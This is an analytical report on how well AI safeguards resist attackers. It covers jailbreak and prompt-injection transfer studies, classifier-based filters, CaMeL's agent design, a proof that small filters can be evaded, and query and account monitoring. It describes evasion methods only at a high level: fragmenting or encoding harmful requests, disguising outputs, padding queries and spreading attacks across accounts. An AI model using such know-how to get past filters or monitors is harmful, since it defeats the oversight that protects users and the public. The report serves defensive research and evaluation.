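The best evidence on attackers with little access comes from the human contest. Contestants couldn't see the weights or any scores, and they didn't know whether a defence was in place. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls and learn whether each attempt had worked. Many real attackers see less, since someone who plants text in a stranger's email usually can't watch what the assistant does with it. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each.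 This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them took part and the search had only one run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Results on the undefended models in the same study also show that whether a model's weights were open made little difference to the search. It succeeded in every scenario on both the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, with a median of 13 queries on Gemini and 14 on Llama. On GPT-5 Mini, which is also closed, it succeeded in 75% of scenarios with a median of 58 queries, so the two closed models differed from each other much more than Gemini differed from Llama.

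### A defence that held equally often against both

A smaller test in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, July 2026) compared informed and uninformed attackers on a single two-part defence. An ordinary program ranks every input by its source (the operator, the user, a document or the web) and lets only sufficiently trusted sources authorise an action. Separately, the language model rewrites untrusted text as plain statements before it answers, to remove any instructions.

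Shkolnikov used one open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, to attack a system running on another, Gemma 4 26B. Each kind of attacker had up to 10 attempts at each of 30 scenarios. The defence kept the model's answer free of the attacker's instructions in 87% of scenarios, both against a white-box attacker and against one who saw only the output. Against a fixed set of attacks, it did so 94% of the time.

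Both results correspond to 26 scenarios out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 95%, so they are consistent with a true gap of about 17 points in either direction. The white-box attacker's main advantage was a working replica of the step that cleans untrusted text, so the test measures the effect of knowing the defence more than the effect of having gradients. The output-only attacker also had help from a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, which judged whether each attempt had worked. A real attacker would have to guess this from an ordinary-looking answer. As Shkolnikov points out, an attacker without this help could do no better, so the real gap may be larger than the measured one. Shkolnikov also designed the defence, and has invited others to attack it.

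None of the 12 attempts to trigger an unauthorised action succeeded, and Shkolnikov proved that none could, by checking every possible combination of source rankings. The program that authorises actions ignores what untrusted text says, so knowing the model's weights doesn't help an attacker get an action authorised. The proof covers only actions, and assumes that the program is secure and labels each source correctly. For a similar reason, the attacks used by Nasr and colleagues were bound to fail in most scenarios against agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted content, so the researchers left such defences out. They note that these defences suit only a limited range of tasks.

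### Transfer attacks

A black-box attacker can gain some of a white-box attacker's advantages through a transfer attack, which means developing an attack on one model and then using it on another. The first model is often an open-weight one on a private machine, where the attacker can make as many attempts as they like. The company that runs the target sees only the finished attack.

This works when the two models share weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer to the target if it works strongly on the practice model and if the two models represent text in similar ways internally. An attacker can increase this similarity by training the practice model on the target's answers to harmless questions. When Angell and colleagues did this, the attacks they developed on the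 practice model transferred better. This method partly copies the target through its interface, and none of the questions need to look suspicious.

Success rates vary widely when attackers develop an attack on one model and use it against another whose weights they cannot see. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) developed jailbreaks on gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, and sent the 40 most harmful ones unchanged to closed models. *JailBound* (2026) and *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) report similar tests with attacks developed on smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Hofer and colleagues also tested their gradient-based injections this way.

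| Study | Practice model | Success on closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 70%, Gemini 3 Flash 70%, Claude Opus 4.7 17.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 15% |
| *Attention-Guided Reward* | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash 71.3%, o4-mini 64% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.2%, GPT-4.1 29.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 20.8% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 7.7%, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under 2% |

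The studies used different harmful requests and different tests of success, so differences of a few points between rows are not meaningful. The gradient-based attacks do stand out for transferring poorly, though. *Attention-Guided Reward* also tried GCG, which had a success rate of 2.0% on o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. GCG produces near-gibberish strings tuned to one model's quirks, whereas attacks in ordinary language exploit something more general, such as a model's tendency to follow plausible requests.

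Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues never used gpt-oss-120b's gradients or scores. Their method reads only the model's replies and would have worked the same way through a commercial service. The public weights help by letting an attacker practise where nobody blocks requests, keeps logs or closes accounts.

Attacks developed on a weak model tend to transfer poorly to a strong one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses attacks from a large public competition. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although they did much better on weaker models. So a closed model that an attacker can query may be a better practice target than an open-weight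 one.

Attacks may also transfer less well to models much larger than the one they were designed for. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) took images designed to jailbreak a 7-billion-parameter model and tested them on two closed models. With these images, the rate of harmful answers rose from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's explanation is that the closed models are at least ten times larger than the 7-billion-parameter model.

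An attacker may not need an open model. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) covers attacks that plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory. An attacker without the weights of either model developed attacks on GPT-5-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-5, and then used them on GPT-5. With one type of memory, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 70% on GPT-5. With another type, the rate dropped from 85% on GPT-5-mini to zero on GPT-5, probably because that memory system needs more precise formatting.

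An attacker who practises on a private copy also can't test against the safeguards the company has put around the real model. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), transferred jailbreaks succeeded 46.67% of the time on GPT-4.1 but 18.67% on GPT-5. In many of the failures, the attack did transfer to GPT-5, which began to write the harmful answer before a separate detection layer cut it off.

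### Minutes for open models, hours for closed ones

Success rates don't measure how much work an attack takes. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute's experts needed about 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and about 5 hours for a well-defended closed one. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, and the institute had found one for every system it had tested.

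That is a fifteenfold difference, but seeing the weights may account for very little of it. The UK AI Security Institute gives three reasons why open-weight models are hard to safeguard: anyone can cheaply remove the trained refusals, anyone can switch off additional monitoring models, and the developer can't patch a weakness in copies that other people hold. All three depend on control over a private copy, so they would not apply to someone who had read the weights but had to attack a version on the company's servers.

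The institute's other timings support this reading. Another company's recent closed model took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, hardly longer than the open one. On one closed model, a universal jailbreak took about 5 hours for requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse, and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The weights were hidden in both cases, but the company had invested more in protecting against the first kind of request.

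Companies can widen the gap through such investment. Between two closed models released six months apart, the time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on these tests at the institute, attributed the improvement mainly to targeted effort, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more intelligent models. Davies reported "much, much less progress" where attackers can manipulate the weights directly. Time-to-jailbreak is a rough metric, as Davies also said. The published times cover a few unnamed systems, depend on one team's skill, and would be much longer for a novice.

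Comparisons of open and closed models can also mislead because the models themselves differ. *SoK* (2025), a survey and test of attacks on language models, applied the same 16 black-box attacks to both groups. The attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time on closed models and 36.8% on open ones. But the rate of harmful answers caused by the attack itself was almost the same, at 20.4% and 21.2%. Much of the ten-point gap therefore seems to come from requests that the open models would have answered anyway. One open model, Ministral 8B, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of requests when asked plainly and 24.8% on average under attack. The closed models also differed from the open ones in size, training and how their companies served them, and *SoK* does not attribute the gap to access alone.

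### When hidden weights matter

An attacker who cannot see the weights knows less about the model and has to send every request to the company's servers. For language models, having to go through the servers has hindered attackers far more than knowing less about the model.

Hiding the weights therefore helps most when an attacker wants dangerous information the model contains, such as how to make a biological weapon, and the company has built strong defences around it. Without a private copy of the model, that attacker may need hours of expert work, and the company may notice and fix the weakness afterwards. Secrecy probably adds little when the company has put little effort into its defences, since one closed model was broken in 30 minutes.

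Access to the weights matters much less when the attacker wants to hijack someone else's assistant, because the attack has to go through the company's service anyway. The attacker can often open an ordinary account and practise on the same assistant, but is limited by the number of attempts and the feedback on each one. When Hofer and colleagues aimed TAP directly at GPT-5, only 4.7% of attempts succeeded, but on 30% of the task combinations at least one of four runs did. A company that looked only at the average would badly underestimate an attacker who keeps trying.

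Hiding the weights also gives little protection to a company that fine-tunes a public model. Hofer and colleagues took injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on three much larger Qwen models. The injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time, compared with 48% to 61% on the original, even though gradient-based attacks usually transfer badly. A fine-tuned version of a model would normally be closer to the original than these larger models are to Qwen3-4B.

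Secrecy protects a closed model more when the model is much more robust than any open one, because attackers have nothing comparable to practise on. That protection could shrink as open models improve, and it also depends on gradient attacks on text remaining as poor as they are now. Nasr and colleagues call current versions unreliable and generally recommend other methods, but nothing in the mathematics prevents a better one. If someone finds one, developers of open-weight models cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

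## Which attackers can input and output checks stop?

Input and output checks can stop attackers who have to go through a company's servers, but they do nothing against someone who runs a private copy of the model. How well they work against the first group depends on what they look for. An ordinary program can block an exact password every time it appears, but no known check recognises dangerous chemistry in every possible wording. The best checks do now make skilled attackers spend many hours looking for a gap.

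### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A classifier here is a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced two of them to guard Claude models. One read each prompt before Claude answered, and the other read the answer as Claude wrote it. Anthropic trained both on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons agents.

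According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, input and output checks together cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised compute use by 23.7% and made Claude refuse a further 0.38% of harmless requests. Contestants in a public bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that later testing exposed. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking prompt. Others got Claude to write answers that looked harmless to a classifier that didn't also check the question. These disguises made Claude less capable. On a set of PhD-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one disguise and to 32.3% under another. An attacker who keeps looking may find a disguise that reduces capability even less.

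The new version, released in January 2026, differs from the old one in three ways. First, a single "exchange" classifier replaces the old pair. It reads the prompt, then re-scores the conversation every few tokens while Claude writes, so it always evaluates the answer together with the prompt. On its own, this classifier uses 50% more compute than the old pair.

Second, a first stage that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. Because the first stage never refuses requests itself, Anthropic can make it oversensitive without annoying users.

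Third, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's activations. These are the numbers that the model computes internally for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are learned during training, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

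Training the probe is harder than running it. The training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to judge half-written answers, and many harmful answers begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. In training, they give the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, which avoids penalising the probe for rating a harmless opening as harmless.

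In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange. If that score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the two. The combination does better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

### The arithmetic of two stages

An invented example shows where the savings come from. Suppose the first stage uses 1% as much computing as the model itself and escalates 5% of traffic to a second stage that uses 25%. The average cost is

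1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25%

Running the second stage on every exchange would add 25% overhead. Sending it only some exchanges also makes refusals rarer. If the first stage passes on 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly flags 1% of those, the system refuses only 0.05 × 1% = 0.05% of harmless traffic.

The share of attacks caught also shrinks, because both stages must flag an attack to block it. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those it receives, together they catch 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. A developer can limit this loss by setting the first stage's threshold low, but that sends more traffic to the second stage.

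The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The first is their rebuilt version of the 2025 pair, which refused fewer requests than the original. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Live requests refused | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
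| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 queries |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 queries |

The final system costs about 40 times less to run than the exchange classifier alone, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged one request in 2,000 for refusal, including any it was right to flag.

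But an average over all traffic can hide a much higher rate among scientists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers. Anthropic later had this problem with a newer model, Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

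### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, for prizes of up to $35,000. They had ordinary API access and tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if a marking scheme gave it at least half as many points as the answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues reported finding no universal jailbreak, because no attack succeeded on all eight questions.

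One attack did reach the high-risk level after 30 hours of work, so it must have succeeded on six or seven questions. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. By that definition, the testers arguably found one.

The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but the counts are too small to rank the four systems with confidence. If the final system had been as weak as the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The prizes, half of the questions and the protected models also changed between rounds.

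Other attackers have done better than the contestants. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported a fully automated attack that beat Constitutional Classifiers, apparently the 2025 version, even though the attacker saw only whether the system had blocked each input.

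A jailbreak can also have serious consequences without being universal. In June 2026, the US government issued a directive to suspend access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic described the jailbreak behind this decision as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026). The models returned about two weeks later. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Being able to add a check this quickly is an advantage over retraining the model. But the 99% figure applies to a technique Anthropic already knew about, and an attacker can switch to another.

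### Fixed rules and exact secrets

A learned classifier makes estimates, so an attacker can search for harmful text that it scores as harmless. A fixed rule is harder to exploit this way. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an authentication token, in a chatbot's hidden instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker could only send messages and read replies, but it adapted after every round of 10 attempts, for up to 500 rounds. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off.

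Defences that relied on the chatbot to protect its own secrets failed after 49 to 277 rounds. A check on incoming messages, which combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier, failed after 39 rounds because people can phrase a request in endless ways. An output filter that used ordinary code to block any reply containing text from the hidden instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

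This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Deep and colleagues measured leaks in much the same way as the filter blocked them, by searching for exact text. If the chatbot had reworded or encoded a secret, the filter would have let it through and the test wouldn't have counted it as a leak. They acknowledge this and suggest adding a second check that looks at meaning. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

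Exact secrets are also unusually easy to protect, because the defender knows every forbidden string in advance and an honest user doesn't need to see any of them. Instructions for a biological weapon can take countless forms, and much of the wording also appears in textbooks, so a list of forbidden strings would miss many dangerous answers and block many harmless ones. A company can avoid leaks of passwords and tokens by keeping them out of the prompt and letting a separate program use them, as Deep and colleagues recommend.

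### CaMeL and prompt injection

Fixed rules can also protect an agent from prompt injection, since the user's request often determines which actions the agent should take. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which builds such rules into the agent. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

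1. A privileged model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The privileged model never sees the email.
3. A quarantined model, which can't use tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as coming from an untrusted source.
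5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the tag against a security policy. If the address isn't one that the user already trusts, it can ask the user for approval.

Willison had proposed splitting the work between two models in 2023. This stops a hidden instruction from adding a step to the program, but the instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The tags and policies deal with this second problem. *CaMeLoT* (2026) also distinguishes protecting the plan from protecting the data that passes through it.

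*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection of the plan "control-flow integrity". Text the agent reads can affect which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows, but can't add a new one. This guarantee doesn't rely on secrecy. Even if an attacker has the weights of both models and the interpreter's source code, and can make the quarantined model return anything, they can't add an action to the program, because the privileged model wrote it without seeing their text. Shkolnikov's rule about which sources may authorise an action works for a similar reason.

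The attacker can still choose the data, so the rest of the protection depends on the policies. Someone has to write and maintain them, and users asked for approval too often may start clicking "yes" without reading. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses other designs that gain security by limiting the tasks an agent can do.

The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems in which a lead agent gives jobs to others. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, even with no security policies switched on. But the researchers built a case in which an attack worked even though all three agents used CaMeL. The lead agent passed on text from a database, and the next agent treated it as a trusted instruction and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider.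 When the researchers sent instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, the attack success rate fell to 0.0%. This reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, but only modestly for the strongest models.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen need plans with many branches, because nobody knows in advance what will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that an attacker can steer such an agent down the wrong branch, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice.

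CaMeL doesn't protect against jailbreaks, because it trusts the user. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list this among its gaps and add that it doesn't inspect the final answer, so if a summary repeats an instruction hidden in a document, a reader may act on it. They propose screening the prompt and the answer as well, which would have the same difficulties as ordinary filters.

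### A mathematical limit on cheap filters

Most filters are much smaller than the models they protect, because running two large models would be slow and expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that this difference in size can make an attack undetectable to the filter.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The maker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, and chooses a random number r. The solution is

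r^(2^t) mod n

This is the remainder when r is squared t times in a row and the result is divided by n. As far as cryptographers know, someone without the primes p and q has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The maker can get the same answer faster by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If t is a billion and n has 2,048 binary digits, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the maker needs a few thousand multiplications.

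Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. They then make the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random numbers. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words, so they feed these numbers to a model that writes innocent prompts. No fast program can tell the resulting prompt from an ordinary one. The target model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

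A filter that can't tell disguised prompts from innocent ones has to block both at the same rate. If it blocks 0.05% of innocent prompts, it blocks only about 0.05% of disguised ones.

The proof rests on five assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter does far less computing than the model.
- The filter has no access to the model's weights or internal calculations.
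- Innocent prompts vary enough to hide the random numbers.
- The target model decodes the hidden request and acts on it.

The last assumption is the most debatable. Ball and colleagues construct a model that behaves this way and concede that it may seem contrived, but argue that an outsider filtering a model without inspecting it must allow for every possible model. They also note that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real thefts, including one of over $60 million in cryptocurrency in 2016.

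Their reply is convincing for a regulator dealing with a model it can't inspect, but less so for a company filtering its own model, because the company can at least test for this behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem by suggesting that any filter can be bypassed. The theorem rules out an external filter that uses little compute and protects every possible model, but not one that works well for a particular model.

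Existing filters have a practical version of the same weakness. In the 2026 conference paper *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball and colleagues tested two small published filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and Google's ShieldGemma let through 79%. Encoding the prompts in simple ways raised those rates to as high as 88% and 92%, respectively. Quanta Magazine reports that a related method also got forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

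A second theorem covers output filters, including some that are more powerful than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, as in a complex business plan that quietly shuts out certain clients. A simple filter is enough when the harm is easy to recognise, as with an exact password.

Anthropic's newer system avoids one of the assumptions because its probe reads the model's internal calculations. A company can also use a checker as capable as the model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, ask Claude to assess each conversation just after answering, which takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a company that refused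 every flagged request would turn away one harmless request in 100, so the method suits later review better than instant blocking. The theorem can't rule out either system, because both avoid assumptions it relies on, but they could still be insecure.

### How checks hold up as access increases

A company can slow an attacker's search by hiding its filter's scores from users, but this doesn't prevent the search. The attacker still learns something from each refusal, and the automated attack that AISI reported needed no other information.

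Hiding the check altogether would reveal less to attackers, but honest users who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had failed or a safeguard had intervened. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with "invisible" safeguards that made the model less useful for people working on frontier AI development. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that critics called this "secret sabotage" and that Anthropic apologised two days after the release.

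A published filter is easier to beat than a private one. Anyone can download Llama Guard and use its scores to refine an attack in private. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on filters relied on such scores. A company that starts from a public filter can make this harder by retraining it on private data, though attacks developed on the original may still work on the retrained version.

When customers fine-tune a model, its activations change, so a probe trained on the original model may become less accurate. The company should test the probe again on each tuned version. If the model's weights are public, an attacker can also calculate the activations and train a similar probe to practise against. The contestants who attacked Anthropic's system had only API access, so their results don't show how well a probe would resist an attacker who had practised this way.

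Someone who runs a private copy of the model can leave out the filter or probe. CaMeL, by contrast, protects the person running the agent, who wants to keep it on. An attacker with a copy of the same model can't switch off CaMeL on the victim's computer.

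## What can monitoring across many requests detect?

Monitoring can detect attackers who have to experiment on the company's servers. A filter that checks each request separately lets an attacker keep trying until one gets through. If the company also keeps a record of earlier requests, each failed attempt is evidence that someone is searching for a working attack, and the company can close the account before they find one.

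Monitoring across many requests helps only if the attacker has to send many of them. Nasr and colleagues' automated search needed a median of 13 queries to hijack an undefended agent running on Gemini, which leaves a monitoring team very little to detect. Good filters give the team more to detect because they make the search longer. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated black-box attack that beat leading single-request classifiers but raised many flags in the process, and recommended that developers monitor traffic in batches. The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and expects that ordinary accounts would probably have lost access.

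### Stateful detection

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed a stateful defence for image classifiers. It keeps a history of queries and looks for a sequence that seems meant to produce an adversarial image, whereas earlier defences judged each image alone.

Black-box attackers, who can't see the model's weights, change an image slightly, send it to the model, and use the answer to choose the next change. *AdvQDet* (2024) calls the resulting stream of similar images an inherent weakness of query-based attacks. It adds that most detectors of adversarial images target the final images of white-box attacks and can't recognise the intermediate images that black-box attackers send.

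The detector works in four steps:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each incoming image into a list of numbers, its fingerprint. Similar images get similar fingerprints.
2. The detector stores the fingerprints of past queries.
3. It finds the k stored fingerprints closest to the new one and averages their distances from it.
4. If the average falls below a threshold, it treats the query as part of an attack.

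In symbols, it raises an alarm when

(1/k) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖ < τ

where E(x) is the fingerprint of the new image, x₁ to xₖ are the closest earlier images, and τ is the threshold. Requiring several close matches avoids an alarm whenever an honest user uploads the same photo twice.

*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), which studies attacks that make a model do a task its owner didn't intend, points out that such a detector raises at most one alarm for every k + 1 queries. With k = 50, a search of 10,000 queries sets off at most 196 alarms. If the company closes an account at each alarm, the attacker needs at most about 200 accounts to finish.

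*Blacklight* (2020) found that comparing fingerprints took so much computation that Chen and colleagues' detector cleared its history after each alarm. The detector caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries on CIFAR-10, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could carry on. The encoder was also hard to train for anything but small images. Blacklight instead uses hashes, short codes computed from pieces of the image that a computer can look up quickly.

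Attackers can also make their queries look less alike. Chen and colleagues themselves introduced "query blinding", a class of attacks that hides the relation between queries. Padding the search with harmless queries also helps attackers, as Eykholt and colleagues showed against a detector that stored only the last 50 queries. If the detector stored more, attackers would need more padding, but it would also hold more innocent images that resemble each other.

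Detectors that flag similar queries face a trade-off between catching attacks and wrongly flagging ordinary users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper bounds on the detection rate of a broad class of these detectors and relate them to the false positive rate. If a detector counts loosely similar images as matches, it flags a parent who uploads twenty photos of the same birthday cake. If it requires closer matches, an attacker can escape by taking bigger steps between queries. Bigger steps give the attacker less precise information, though, so the detector may slow down an attack that it fails to catch.

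Similarity between requests is harder to use for detecting attacks when the requests are text. Two attempts to get the same dangerous answer may share no words, while thousands of students may ask nearly identical questions before an exam. Companies that run language models therefore also look at which requests their filters have flagged and what the accounts that sent them have in common.

### Linking accounts

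Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 requests to find a working jailbreak, and a filter flags 5% of them. If all the requests came from one account, its 500 flags would be hard to miss. If the attacker spreads them over 1,000 accounts, each account sends 10 requests and gets an average of 0.5 flags. If the flags fall at random, about 60% of the accounts get none, and a company that closes accounts after three flags would close only about a dozen of the 1,000.

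If the company can link the accounts, it can attribute all 500 flags to one attacker. Ordinary customers would produce only about five flags in 10,000 requests, based on the rate of one per 2,000 that Anthropic measured in its trial on live traffic.

Linking accounts can wrongly group unrelated users. Everyone at a university may share an internet address, and an honest reseller may pay for hundreds of customers with one card. If a company closes every linked account at once, a wrong link can cut off many legitimate users.

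### Copying campaigns

The most detailed public evidence on linked accounts concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges.

| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic cites |
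|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

A filter that checks each request separately had little chance of detecting this activity. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as many honest customers do. It stood out only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

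Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But millions of exchanges had already taken place by the time Anthropic detected the campaign, and closing an account doesn't retrieve the answers already collected through it.

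Anthropic made the attributions itself, and outsiders can't check the metadata. The company also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic are good evidence that accounts are linked, but weaker evidence of who controls them.

By September 2026, Anthropic had disrupted larger campaigns, which it described as attacks from seven China-based developers, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, and counted more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with fewer than 700 in the campaigns disclosed in February. Accounts this active should be easier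 to spot, although some honest businesses send that many requests too.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. These requests are harder to spot because they come from real people with varied problems, so they lack the repetition that exposed the data analyst prompts. To find them, a company has to rely more on evidence about the accounts, such as shared infrastructure.

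### False alarms

Copying on this scale takes many requests. People who want help with a weapon may be far fewer, and it is hard, even with an accurate detector, to find a few attackers among many users.

If 100 of a service's million accounts belong to attackers, a detector that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts will flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest customers. Automatically closing every flagged account would cut off about 11 honest customers for every attacker. If 10,000 of the million accounts belonged to attackers, the same detector would flag 9,000 attackers and 990 honest customers, so automatic closure would usually be right.

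When attackers are rare, a company can run a second test on the accounts flagged by the first. Suppose the first test flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest customers. If the second flags 90% of those attackers and 1% of those honest customers, 81 attackers and about 10 honest customers remain. This assumes that the two tests make different mistakes, but a virologist whose ordinary work triggers one test for dangerous biology will probably trigger another.

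Developers have published little that would let outsiders do this arithmetic for real services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and acknowledges that they aren't typical. They show that the company can find organised groups, but they can't be used to estimate what share it finds.

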